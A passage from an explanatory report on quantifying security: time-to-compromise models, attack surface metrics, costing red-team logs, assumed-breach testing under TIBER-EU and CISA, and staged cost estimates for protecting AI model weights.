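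P₁ = 1 − exp(−0.2) = 0.18, u = 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001, t₂ = 5.8 × 11/6 = 10.6 days, and t₃ = 30.42 × 1.5 + 5.8 = 51.4 days.

The expected time is 8.9 days, nearly all of it from the second term. The table shows what happens as the hospital fixes flaws.

| Known flaws | An exploit is ready | No known flaw is usable | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% | 8.9 days |
| 4 | 8% | 6% | 11.4 days |
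| 2 | 4% | 25% | 18.7 days |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 51.4 days |

Fixing six of the hospital's ten flaws adds only two and a half days to the time an attacker needs, and most of the benefit comes from fixing the last two. McQueen and colleagues found something similar in a real control system. A set of improvements removed 86 percent of the system's known flaws, but the main attack path ran through a component that lost only 42 percent of its own. The time needed to compromise that component rose by just 13 to 30 percent, depending on the attacker's skill.

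*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) uses a *compromise graph* to model attacks on a whole system. Each point on the graph is a stage of an attack, and each line between two points is labeled with the expected time for that step. An analyst can use the graph to look for the quickest route to the target.

The formula is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, but its absolute figures depend heavily on constants from about 2005. The RAND study in the previous section found that exploits took a median of 22 days to build. Replacing the formula's 5.8 days with 22 raises the expected time for the server with ten flaws from 8.9 days to 33. Iannacone and Bridges (2019) surveyed security evaluation methods in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* and found that researchers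 rarely check how much such inputs affect the result, even though accurate inputs are hard to find.

The assumption about known flaws matters even more for a strong attacker. An expert who can exploit any flaw needs 21 days against a server with no known flaws, and the hospital can't raise that figure by fixing more known flaws. An attacker who already has a zero-day for the server doesn't fit the formula, since P₁ counts only exploits for known flaws. That attacker presumably needs about a day, the time the formula gives for using a ready exploit. The formula also leaves out the defenders, who might notice the intruder on day three.

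Later researchers kept the idea but changed the mathematics. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) points to mathematical and methodological faults in the original and proposes a version based on the β-distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *A Model-Based Time-to-Compromise Estimator to Assess the Security Posture of Vulnerable Networks* (Alshawish, Spielvogel and de Meer, 2019) offers an estimator for networks. Even with better mathematics, these models need good data on how long attackers take.

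### Attack surface

In *An Attack Surface Metric* (2005), Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, measured how many ways a program lets an outsider send data in or get data out. Their method doesn't require knowing any of the program's flaws. They counted three kinds of resource: *methods* (functions that take input from outside or send output), *channels* (such as network connections) and *data* (such as files that both the program and an outsider can use).

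Each resource contributes to the attack surface in proportion to its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights a user needs to call it. The analyst assigns numbers to both. The attack surface consists of three totals, one for each kind of resource.

Suppose the hospital's records program has 20 methods that outsiders can reach. Four of them run with an administrator's privileges (damage 5) and need no login (effort 1), so each scores 5. The other 16 run with an ordinary user's privileges (damage 3) and need a login (effort 3), so each scores 1. The scores total 36. If the next version requires a login for the four administrator methods, each of those scores 5/3 and the total falls to about 23. If the channels and data haven't changed, the new version has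 a smaller attack surface, and its developers can work this out before anybody has found a flaw in either version.

Attack surface totals work well for comparing versions of one product, because most of the code is the same and the analyst can apply the same numbers to both. Comparing very different products is much harder, since a method in a records program and a method in a firewall may have little in common. Even two versions of one product can be impossible to rank. If the new version removes methods but adds a network connection, its total for methods is lower but its total for channels is higher, and somebody has to decide how much each total matters.

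None of the totals is a cost. An effort value of 3 means only that the analyst considers access with a login harder to get than access without one, not that it takes three hours or costs $3,000. The measure also ignores how well the programmers wrote each method, so a program with one badly written method could be much easier to break into than a program with 100 well-written ones.

### Two servers and several rankings

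The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Suppose the hospital has two ways to set up its records server. In design A, the server faces the internet directly and has two known flaws. In design B, the attacker has to get through two other machines first, and each of the three machines has ten known flaws. The attacker is the same as in the worked case, and any one flaw is enough to take over a machine.

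| Measure | Design A | Design B | Looks more secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 2 | 30 | A |
| Different sequences of flaws that reach the records | 2 | 1,000 | A |
| Machines on the shortest path | 1 | 3 | B |
| McQueen time, different software on each machine | 18.7 days | 26.8 days | B |
| McQueen time, same software on each machine | 18.7 days | 10.9 days | A |
| Tricking a doctor into revealing a password | $2,000 | $2,000 | Neither |

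The two McQueen rows differ because an exploit for the first machine in design B also works on the other two if they run the same software. The first machine then takes 8.9 days to compromise, and the others take one day each. In the last row, a doctor's password opens the records in both designs, so the choice between A and B may not matter much under the cheapest-path rule for whole systems.

*Formal Analysis of Security Metrics and Risk*, by Krautsevich, Martinelli and Yautsiukhin, defines risk as expected yearly loss and examines mathematically which common metrics reliably change with it. The number of possible attacks and the length of the shortest attack have the weakest of the four kinds of link to risk that the paper defines. An analyst can infer the direction of a change in risk only from the smallest possible change in either metric, with everything else held constant, and sometimes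 risk doesn't change at all. Neither metric can show whether A or B is riskier, because the two designs differ in many ways at once.

Krautsevich and colleagues also objected to measuring an attack by its minimum cost. They split the cost in two. The *fixed cost* is what an attacker must pay before trying at all, such as the price of information about a flaw. The *changing cost*, usually time, raises the probability of success. An attacker with a given budget for the changing cost divides it among the steps so as to make

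P = F₁(c₁) × F₂(c₂) × … × Fₙ(cₙ)

as large as possible, where cᵢ is the spending on step i and Fᵢ is that step's success curve. For example, take two steps with exponential curves and an average effort of $100,000 each. An attacker who splits $200,000 evenly has a 40 percent chance of completing both, while one who spends $50,000 on the first and $150,000 on the second has 31 percent. This fits the five-part requirement much better than a minimum cost does, but it needs a success curve for every step.

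### Tests against real attacks

Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) reviewed 90 papers published between 1981 and 2008 that proposed ways to quantify security. Most didn't check their numbers against data from real systems. They also relied on assumptions, such as independence between events, with little evidence that these held in practice. Verendel concluded that researchers had given little reason to believe they could measure security, though he didn't conclude that it was impossible.

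Hannes Holm answered part of this criticism in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), which analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A lognormal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. A Pareto distribution, which has many short times and a few extremely long ones, was a better fit than the exponential for the time to the first intrusion. Successive intrusions on the same computer also tended to come closer together.

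Holm's result doesn't directly contradict the student experiment, because a mixture of different computers can produce such a pattern even if the time to intrusion is exponentially distributed for each one. Suppose half of the computers are broken into once a month on average and the other half once every 100 months. After a year, nearly all of the first half have been broken into, and the computers that haven't been have a rate about 50 times lower than the original average. But applying the average rate to every computer would be badly wrong for most of them. Holm also measured calendar time instead of effort, so his figures partly reflect how often attackers tried.

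Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, came closer to measuring effort. They compared the time taken by each of 34 successful attacks in an international cyber defence exercise with 18 metrics built from the severity scores of the target's flaws. The scores alone didn't predict the times accurately. Metrics that used all of a system's flaws did better than those that used only the most severe one.

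This is compatible with the rule that attackers take the easiest path, because they don't know in advance which path is easiest, and a system with many flaws gives them more chances to find a workable one. The most severe flaw also may not be the easiest to exploit. A bigger problem is that the sample included only successful attacks, so it left out systems that attackers tried and failed to break into.

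Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci's *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014) suggests that evidence of exploits is a better input than severity. They checked which flaws attackers had used and estimated how much risk different patching policies would have removed. Fixing flaws with high severity scores reduced risk by about 4 percent, no better than choosing flaws at random. Prioritizing flaws with a published demonstration exploit reduced it by up to 45 percent, and prioritizing those in exploit kits traded by criminals reduced it by up to 80 percent.

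McQueen's formula treats all V flaws on a machine alike, including many that criminals never use. To assess its defence against ordinary criminals, the hospital would do better to count the flaws with exploits in circulation. That count would be little help in assessing its defence against the $200,000 attacker, who can pay three experienced intruders for six months to write their own exploits.

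## How a red-team exercise becomes a cost estimate

The models in the previous section need data on how long attackers take, and real attackers rarely provide any. A red team can log its hours, purchases and mistakes as it works. A costed red-team estimate converts that log into a figure for what some other attacker would have to spend. The conversion takes a lot of judgement, and in the example below the figure varies by a factor of three depending on what the analyst counts.

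### The DARPA experiments

Around 2000, DARPA's Information Assurance Program ran experiments to test hypotheses about layered defences and defences that change during an attack. According to abstracts listed by Sciweavers, this programme and a related one ran more than a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams.

Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed a way to measure attackers' effort in "Adversary work factor as a metric for information assurance", a paper from *NSPW 2000*, a workshop held in Ireland that September. They hypothesized, as quoted by Bellevue University, that an adversary's work factor can be measured and gives valuable insight into where a complex system is strong or weak. Wood and Julie Bouchard, a member of Sandia's red team, then proposed the *red team work factor*, which uses the red team's own effort as the measurement.

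The claim about insight has held up better than the claim about measurement. In May 2001, 37 specialists met in Virginia to discuss how to rate the security of systems. *Information Assurance Measures and Metrics*, by Vaughn, Henning and Siraj, classes adversary work factor as a form of penetration testing. It reports that penetration techniques are not truly repeatable, but that the participants largely agreed the results were useful. Poor reproducibility was also one of Sandia's reasons for rejecting the red team work factor. But results can be useful even if they aren't repeatable. For example, two red teams could both show that a hospital's backup system is its weak point, even if one needed 40 hours to get in and the other 200.

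Sandia's *Keep telling yourself* describes an exercise in which the lab's red team used only publicly available attacks, announced them in advance, and still broke in. The team then shared data on where and when it had attacked and how long the defences had lasted. Sandia's *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* (2008) reports that early red-team experiments showed that the placement of network protections makes a big difference to how well they work. This kind of finding only requires comparing layouts, so it can be right even if the team is much faster or slower than a real attacker.

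Some requirements used a red team to test systems. One that Sanders presented in a keynote talk called for a system that keeps all its critical functions under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning, and that stops 95 percent of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours. This is close to the five-part requirement, with the team's class in place of skills and budget. But the test is meaningful only if Class-A is defined, because a weaker team would let a weaker system pass.

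### Choosing the attacker and the rules

*Red Team Metrics*, a Sandia training course (Clem, Mateski and colleagues, 2008), begins with the customer's business questions. The team leader chooses metrics that help answer them, and the team collects the data, analyses the risk and reports it. If the hospital asks whether an attacker with a $200,000 budget could copy the patient records, the team needs to estimate an absolute cost, but it doesn't need one if the hospital asks which of two firewalls to buy.

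The team then needs an attacker to imitate. Sandia's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008) describes eight generic threat levels, which replaced older labels such as "cyber terrorist" and "organized crime". Four of them are:

| Threat level | Technical staff | Time available | Computer skills | Inside access | Need for stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds | Years to decades | High | High | High |
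| 4 | Tens | Weeks to months | High | Medium | High |
| 6 | A few individuals | Weeks to months | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 8 | A few individuals | Days to weeks | Low | Low | Low |

The hospital's attacker, with three people, six months and no account, comes closest to level 6. The full matrix also rates the attacker's commitment. At the middle rating, the group accepts that a member may go to prison. The matrix has no column for money. Sandia treats money as a "resource multiplier" because it does nothing until the attacker spends it, and even then it may not improve the attacker's abilities. A dollar budget therefore has to come with a statement of what it can buy.

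The *rules of engagement* set out what the team may do. They might exclude certain servers, forbid bribery, or require the team to stop if it could endanger patients. Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) advises planning the measurements before an experiment starts and keeping the rules from being too limiting. The exercise won't measure the cost of forbidden methods, which an attacker could still use. The hospital and the team should also agree in advance when to stop looking for flaws, since there are always more to find.

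### Keeping the log

Sandia divides the cost of an attack into *discovery* (finding an opportunity), *development* (preparing the attack) and *execution* (carrying it out). A useful log lists each person's hours and each purchase under one of these headings, with the activity and date. If the log contains only "480 hours, access obtained", nobody can work out later which hours a different attacker would need.

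The log should include dead ends because a real attacker doesn't know in advance which path will work. It should also include easy ways in that the team didn't use. In Sandia's example, the team calculates the time needed to pick the lock on the front door and also records that the back door has no lock.

The team should record any help it receives, such as a network diagram, a temporary account, or an administrator who ignores an alarm because a test is under way. It also has to account for what it already knew. *Red Team Methodology* points out that red teams learn from each assessment, and that this learning sometimes gets in the way of answering the assessment's questions. A team on its third visit to the hospital may find the records server in ten minutes because it spent two weeks finding it on its first visit.

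### Pricing the log

The basic calculation is

C = Σhw + Σp + Σg,

where h is the number of hours spent on an activity, w is what the attacker would pay per hour for someone with the necessary skills, p is the price of a purchase, and g is an adjustment for a difference between the team and the attacker. An adjustment is positive if the attacker lacks something the team had, and negative if the attacker has something the team lacked.

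A red team's fee differs from the cost of an attacker's labour because the fee also covers the consultancy's insurance, sales staff, office and time spent writing the report. The attacker's labour might be much cheaper, or it might be more expensive if skilled people want extra pay for the risk of prison.

Time is one of the harder things to adjust for. Sandia says that operational red teams, which imitate an active adversary in a realistic setting, usually have less time to prepare than real adversaries do. An attacker with more time may find a cheaper path or just spend more hours on the same one. Unless the team has reason to think one is more likely, it should widen the range instead of moving the estimate up or down.

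Reporting a range is also more honest than reporting a single figure. Clem and colleagues quote Douglas Hubbard, author of *How to Measure Anything*, who defines measurement as observations that reduce uncertainty rather than eliminate it. In his view, a number with no stated error can be a sign that nobody used empirical methods to get it. Sandia also warns teams not to let decision-makers draw them into arguments about specific values. The hospital's managers, for example, would have an interest in a figure above $200,000.

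### A worked activity log

Suppose the hospital has given its doctors hardware login keys, which stop the $2,000 fake login page from the earlier examples. It hires a three-person red team to get from the internet to the records server. The team keeps this log:

| Activity | Hours | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the hospital's staff and systems | 50 | – | Useful throughout |
| Build a fake login page and send it to doctors | 40 | $500 | Failed |
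| Search the patient website for flaws | 150 | $1,500 | Failed |
| Write malware that the hospital's antivirus program misses | 120 | $4,000 | Worked |
| Email the malware to staff | 30 | $500 | Gained control of a clerk's computer |
| Find the password of the backup program | 80 | – | Worked |
| Log in to the records server and copy a test file | 10 | – | Reached the objective |
| Attend meetings, make safety checks and write the report | 100 | – | No use to an attacker |

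An attacker would have no reason to do the last 100 hours, which leaves 480. That is four weeks of full-time work for three people. At $100 an hour, roughly the labour rate in RAND's study of exploits, the log supports several estimates:

| What the estimate covers | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|
| Only the steps that led to the records | $33,500 |
| The failed attempts as well | $54,500 |
| Finding the server without help, and staying anonymous | $59,500–71,500 |
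| The same, for an attacker who already has the malware | $43,500–55,500 |
| Buying a supplier's login, which the rules forbade | $24,000–36,000 |

The failed attempts add $21,000. An attacker who starts from nothing would probably waste time too, though perhaps on different ideas. A thief who had read the red team's report could skip the failures and spend only the $33,500. If the team had happened to try the email first, it would have logged no failures, even though the hospital's defences would be the same.

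The third estimate adjusts for two advantages the team had. A hospital employee told the team which server held the records, and the team thinks finding it without help would have taken another 20 to 80 hours, or $2,000 to $8,000. The team also had permission to attack, so it never had to hide who it was. The estimate adds $3,000 to $9,000 for the untraceable servers an attacker would need and the extra work of using them.

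The malware accounts for $16,000 of the total, but an attacker can reuse it. If the hospital is one of ten victims, its share is $1,600. If the team had already written the malware for a previous client, the log would show no hours for it, and the estimate would be $16,000 too low for an attacker who had to write their own. So the log should record the cost of making or replacing every tool, including those the team brought with it.

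The last row covers a path the team could not legally test. A company that maintains the hospital's scanners can log in from outside, but the hospital has no right to authorise an attack on another company's account. The row assumes that a criminal could buy a working login for $5,000 and tried it first, skipping the malware, the emails and both failed attempts. This estimate is the lowest in the table and has the least evidence behind it, because the path is untested and the price is a guess.

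All five estimates are far below $200,000, so the hospital can see that it has a problem without deciding which is best. If its requirement were met, an attacker with $200,000 would succeed at most one time in 20, but the red team succeeded on its only attempt. The employee's help weakens this evidence only a little, because it saved at most $8,000. If the requirement were $50,000, whether the hospital had a problem would depend on which estimate it used.

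The log also leaves out part of the attack. The team copied a harmless test file because the rules didn't allow it to take real records. Copying the whole database would take longer and might set off an alarm, but the exercise didn't measure how much longer or test whether an alarm would go off.

### Derbyshire's adversary cost framework

Most organisations can't hire a red team for every attack they worry about. In his Lancaster University doctoral thesis, *Anticipating Adversary Cost*, Derbyshire (2022) developed a way for risk assessors to estimate an attacker's costs from data they already have. His initial interviews with practitioners confirmed a gap he had found in the literature: assessors can gather reliable data on flaws and on the harm a breach would do, but they often speculate about the attacker.

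To find out which costs matter to attackers, Derbyshire worked with people who break into systems professionally. He used interviews and an ethnographic method built around a practical attack scenario. Three factors came out of this work:

- *Time* covers the actions an attacker has to carry out and the knowledge needed for them.
- *Finance* covers what the attacker has to pay.
- *Risk* is the danger to the attacker, such as the chance that the defender notices.

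The framework gives its results in hours and pounds. It has no separate total for risk, but the assessor uses risk to adjust both figures. For example, a cautious attacker might spend more hours working slowly or more money on servers that are hard to trace.

The assessor first breaks the attack into *tactics*, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known methods. For each tactic, the assessor notes which defences are in place, lists what the attacker would have to do and buy, and gives a lower and an upper bound for each item. The framework treats these bounds as a confidence interval on a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of high ones. This shape is sensible for attack times because they can't be negative, and a task that usually takes a day can take a month if something goes wrong.

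Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that writing a convincing email with a malicious attachment takes between 10 and 80 hours. For a lognormal distribution with bounds L and U,

median = √(L × U), σ = ln(U/L)/3.29, and mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The median is 28 hours and the mean is 35. The midpoint of the range, 45 hours, overestimates both. If the assessor raised the upper bound to 160 hours, the median would rise to 40 and the mean to 57, so the mean depends heavily on how long the assessor thinks the slowest cases could take.

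Derbyshire's example follows an attacker who sends such an email, known as *spear-phishing* when it targets particular people. The attacker then uses stolen passwords to move between the victim's computers through SMB, the file-sharing system in Windows. For each of these tactics, Derbyshire starts with estimates of hours and pounds, removes duplicated effort, adjusts for risk and calculates a cost. Derbyshire then combines these costs into one for the whole attack, which is difficult when the stages depend on one another.

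Duplicates can occur within a tactic or between tactics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the email takes 20 to 80 hours and moving between computers takes 15 to 60, and that both figures include 5 to 10 hours for setting up a server to control the malware. The attacker sets up the server only once, so the assessor should reduce the second estimate to between 10 and 50 hours. The same applies to knowledge, since an attacker who has studied the hospital's staff to write the email doesn't have to study them again to guess whose computer is worth reaching.

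Derbyshire then ran a pilot and a round of interviews in which risk-assessment practitioners judged the framework's validity and usefulness. Interviews can show whether assessors understand the method and would use it, but not whether a step estimated at 28 hours takes an attacker about 28 hours. A stronger test would compare a red team's log with the cost ranges assessors estimated before the attack. If the ranges are 90 percent intervals, about nine in ten should contain the recorded time.

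### A wargame with estimated costs

*Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (Colbert, Kott and Knachel, 2018) analyses an exercise at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a red team estimated the cost of its attacks against different defences. The target was a fictitious factory that made packaged meals. The red team and the defenders studied the same description of the plant, planned separately, and then met to share their plans. The red team proposed five attacks. The defenders proposed 15 protective measures, which formed four packages costing from $65,000 to $264,000.

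The red team gave some costs in dollars, including bribes, and others in hours, which the analysis priced at $1,000 per hour. The table compares the case with no added defences to the case with the most expensive package.

| Attack | Cost, no added defences | Chance of success | Cost, $264,000 package | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack the wireless network's password | $244,000 | 100% | $272,000 | 8% |
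| Get an employee to plant a device or malware | $65,000 | 100% | $69,000 | 0.1% |
| Get an accomplice hired | $320,000 | 100% | $344,000 | 0% |
| Infect the machine that prepares software updates | $35,000 | 50% | $39,000 | 11% |
| Infect a USB device such as a mouse | $40,000 | 50% | $40,000 | 25% |

The $264,000 spent on defences barely changes the cost of an attempt. For the wireless attack, the defences raise that cost by 11 percent but cut the chance of success by 92 percent. The cost columns alone therefore show almost none of the defences' benefit.

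Dividing an attack's cost by its probability of success gives the cost per expected success. Without added defences, the lowest figure is $65,000, for the attack through an employee. A defence package costing $65,000 raises the minimum to $138,000, and one costing $144,000 raises it to $160,000. The two most expensive packages don't raise it further, because the cheapest attack is then the infected USB device, and they do no more to stop it than the $144,000 one.

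Nobody carried out any of these attacks. The exercise showed which attacks and defences the two teams thought of, but the hours, bribes and probabilities were all estimates. Colbert and colleagues acknowledge that figures from experts can be subjective, inconsistent or unreliable. They present the calculations as a way to help both teams choose strategies, and add that the process makes the teams state their assumptions and notice where they disagree.

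The assumed hourly rate can change how the attacks rank by cost. The wireless attack takes 244 hours: 120 for research, 120 for password cracking and four for setting up control of the machinery. A computer can do most of the cracking unattended, so $1,000 an hour seems too high for that work. The rate may also cover a whole team. At $100 an hour, the wireless attack would cost $24,400 without added defences. It would go from second most expensive to cheapest if the dollar figures for the other attacks stayed the same.

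The value of the target matters just as much. Colbert and colleagues calculate the attacker's expected gain as

u = bP − C,

where b is the benefit from success, P is the probability of success and C is the cost. The text gives b as $100,000, but the published results fit only a benefit of $1 million. At $1 million, the USB attack earns an average of $210,000 against any of the four packages. At $100,000, every attack loses money against every package, and the cheapest one would be enough to deter an attacker who cared only about profit.

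Sandia recommends either asking several experts or performing the attacks and measuring them, and notes that asking experts can be cheaper. The factory's owners could combine the two by using the experts' figures to decide what to test. The USB attack would be a good choice, because its 25 percent chance of success makes the more expensive packages look like poor value. They could leave infected devices around a test site and count how many employees plugged one in, which would cost far less than the $120,000 difference between the second package and the most expensive one.

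## Costing an attack stage by stage, starting from an assumed breach

In the previous section, the hospital's red team spent 390 of its 480 useful hours getting control of one clerk's computer. It then needed only 90 hours, or $9,000 of labour, to reach the patient records. The hospital had therefore paid mostly for a test of its email and website. If the clerk had been on holiday that week, the team might have used up its budget outside the network, and the hospital would never have learned about the backup program's password.

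An *assumed breach* exercise gives the team an initial foothold and tests what it can do from there. The hospital could hand over a clerk's computer and login on the first day, and the team could then spend all 480 hours on the defences behind them. The team can also cost each stage of the attack separately, with its own starting point, log and estimate, even if it would never have got through the previous stage.

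A foothold is only one of the things a defender can hand over.

| What the defender provides | What it represents | What the team can then test |
|---|---|---|
| A computer on the internal network | An employee who opened a malicious email | How hard it is to get from there to the records |
| An employee's login | A bribed, tricked or disgruntled employee | Limits on what one employee can reach |
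| Source code and design documents | Stolen files, or months of studying the system | Flaws that an outsider would take a long time to find |
| Control of one program, as a simulated zero-day | A secret exploit for that program | Whether the damage spreads beyond it |

To simulate a zero-day in an administrator's browser, the hospital runs the testers' software on the administrator's computer with whatever rights the exploit would have gained. That costs almost nothing, while a real Chrome exploit chain might cost $3 million. The test is just as informative about the defences behind the browser, but it doesn't measure how hard the browser is to break. Unlike the other three, source code usually makes a stage cheaper instead of removing it.

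### Leg-ups in tests of banks

Financial regulators call this kind of help a *leg-up*. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how red teams should attack the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. The testers get at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets, called flags. Their plan divides the time for each scenario into three stages: getting in, moving through the network, and acting on the target and getting out.

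The ECB argues that testers should get leg-ups because real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law. Norges Bank (2023), the Norwegian central bank, says the testers' two biggest limitations are the fixed length of the test and their ignorance of the firm's security controls. Under TIBER-EU, the firm may give the testers information before they start, provided that an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and fewer ethical constraints. The firm also plans leg-ups for later, each with a deadline. If the testers haven't reached a milestone by its deadline, the control team can give them the access they lack.

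*Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by the security company mnemonic, ranks the forms of help a firm can give its testers. The best is information the testers could have found themselves, followed by assistance with a task they can't do under the test's constraints, and then access that a real attacker could have obtained. The firm should give the minimum help needed for the scenario to continue. The ECB says the firm shouldn't hand over the flags or switch off security controls.

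These tests are no longer just voluntary. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, provides for threat-led tests of certain financial firms, according to an ECB guide for supervisors (2025). The detailed rules, which Glama reproduces, allow a leg-up when the testers can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, including when they lack time or resources. Britain's CBEST scheme also tests live systems and requires accredited outside testers, according to a comparison on doratlpt.pages.dev.

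TIBER-EU requires testers to log their actions and list every leg-up in their report, so an analyst could work out how long they spent on each stage, even though the test doesn't produce a pass, a fail or a price. Where the testers needed a leg-up, the log gives only a lower bound on the time that stage would have taken. If they tried for five weeks to get in and then received a login, getting in without it would have taken this team more than five weeks, but the log doesn't show how much more.

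### A published assessment by CISA

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team assessments for organisations that ask for them. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes one that lasted about three months at an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation. The team started with no knowledge of the organisation's technology.

| When | What happened |
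|---|---|
| Before entry | The team sent tailored emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security control stopped both. |
| Entry | The team found a *web shell*, a hidden program for controlling a server through the web, which somebody had left behind after earlier security testing. |
| Within a week of entry | The team had lasting access to four Linux servers. |
| About two weeks after entry | It controlled a *domain controller*, which manages logins for the Windows network. |
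| Over several weeks | Defenders removed much of the team's access, then agreed to stop blocking it and only watch. |
| Later | The team reached a dashboard for monitoring industrial equipment, but found no route to the network the equipment was on. |

The two weeks from entry to domain controller are a useful measurement because they cover one stage with a clear start and end. The later timings are harder to use. CISA told the organisation about the web shell as soon as the team had used it, because anyone else could have used it too. This set off a hunt that a real intruder might have avoided. The defenders' agreement to stand down, by contrast, made the team's work much easier, so timings after that point show how fast an intruder can move when nobody interferes.

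The team also tested whether it could get data out, which the hospital's team didn't do at any scale. It tried to send one gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer, but something, probably a web proxy, blocked the transfer. It then managed to send the same amount in blocks of 100 megabytes. The defenders cut off the computer it had used, but only hours after the data had left.

### RAND's terms for testing AI developers

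In its study of how AI developers can protect their model weights, RAND (2024) recommends a form of assumed breach that is generous to the attacker. The recommendation applies at SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At that level, RAND says, a defender has to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, because they work for the defender, have zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than its developers have.

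The testers must come from outside the company and be skilled enough to simulate such an attacker. RAND expects many of them to have worked for groups such as Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days, and to have a record of finding and exploiting flaws. The testers receive the system's design, its source code and an employee's login. They can request any other access that lets them test a different part of the system. They pay special attention to the software through which employees use the weights, including how it verifies users' identities.

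RAND also recommends that the team have "substantial funding" for complicated attacks, but gives no figure. A company that spent $200,000 on the exercise and one that spent $5 million could both say they had met the recommendation. If both teams failed, the failure of the $5 million team would be much better evidence of security, but a reader who knew only that each company had followed the recommendation couldn't tell which result was stronger.

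The strictest term concerns *independent security layers*, which RAND defines as layers that should each stay secure even if an attacker has completely undermined all the others. SL3 requires two. The testers attack each one separately, and if either fails, the whole system has failed.

This rule is much more demanding than adding up the costs of the two layers. Suppose a company wants stealing its weights to cost at least $1 million, and each layer would cost $900,000 to defeat. Defeating both would cost $1.8 million, but the company still fails RAND's rule, because an attacker who already has a zero-day for one layer would pay only the $900,000 to defeat the other. RAND gives occasional zero-days and novel methods as the reason for having independent layers.

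Testing the layers separately can't prove that they're independent. Both might run on the same operating system, and if the testers miss a flaw in it, both layers pass. An attacker who finds the flaw may then get through both layers at the cost of getting through one.

### Combining the stages

Suppose an AI developer commissions three exercises, each starting where the previous stage would end, and gets these estimates:

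| Stage | Cost of one try | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get onto the company's network | $300,000 | 0.5 |
| 2. Reach the servers that hold the weights | $100,000 | 0.6 |
| 3. Copy the weights out | $200,000 | 0.4 |

The three stages add up to $600,000, which pays for one try at each. All three tries succeed only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12 percent of the time. The developer commissioned separate exercises because a single team making one pass from the outside would have had only a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent chance of reaching stage 3 and testing it at all.

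An attacker who fails may be able to try again, and the cost of success then depends on how far back a failure sends them. If they can repeat just the stage that failed, stage 1 takes two tries on average, and the expected cost is

c₁/p₁ + c₂/p₂ + c₃/p₃ = $600,000 + $167,000 + $500,000 ≈ $1.27 million,

where c is the cost of one try and p is its chance of success. If any failure forces them to start again from the beginning, a full attempt costs $410,000 on average, because many attempts end before the later stages. About eight attempts are needed for one success:

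(c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃) / (p₁p₂p₃) = $410,000 / 0.12 ≈ $3.4 million.

The stages are equally hard in both cases. The difference of more than $2 million comes entirely from what happens after a failure, which depends largely on whether the defenders notice. If they do, they can shut the attacker out; otherwise the attacker still has the foothold and can try something else the next day.

The success curve also depends on whether the attacker has to repeat only the failed stage or start over after each failure. With $600,000, the chance of success is 12 percent in both cases, since there is no money for retries. With $1 million, it is 44 percent if only the failed stage has to be repeated and 20 percent if the attacker has to start over. With $2 million, the chances are 90 percent and 42 percent, respectively.

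It also matters which failures the defenders detect. Suppose that a detected failure forces a fresh start and an undetected one doesn't.

| Failures the defenders detect | Expected cost of success |
|---|---|
| None | $1.27 million |
| Stage 1 only | $1.27 million |
| Stage 2 only | $1.67 million |
| Stage 3 only | $2.42 million |
| All | $3.42 million |

Detecting failed attempts to copy the weights is worth the most, because the attacker then loses everything spent on the first two stages. Detecting failed attempts to get in adds nothing in this model, because the attacker would have restarted stage 1 anyway. But the model assumes that nobody notices a stage that succeeds. An alarm that detects a successful entry could be worth far more than detecting failures at any stage, just as an alarm at the fence gave the guards more time than one at the inner door.

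The CISA assessment falls between the two extremes. The team used a different method to keep its access on each of the four Linux servers, so that defenders who found one would be less likely to find the rest. This took a little extra work, but it was meant to keep detection from forcing a fresh start. It worked, since the defenders spent weeks removing the team's access and never removed all of it. Similarly, the control blocked the team's first transfer, of a gigabyte, but nobody acted on it quickly enough to stop the team from repeating that one stage.

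The $3.4 million figure also assumes that each fresh start is like the first. A later start could cost more, because the defenders may have fixed the flaw that let the attacker in, or less, because the attacker now knows the network and has working tools.

### Where stage estimates go wrong

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the stages are independent. In the CISA assessment, a single misconfigured file share held 61 private keys for Linux servers, a file with a working Windows username and password, and the certificate that led to the domain controller. An analyst who treated the Linux and Windows stages as separate obstacles would have overestimated how hard it was to get through both. In the example above, if every network open to stage 3 is also open to stage 2, the chance of getting through both is 40 percent instead of 24, and a single pass succeeds 20 percent of the time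 instead of 12.

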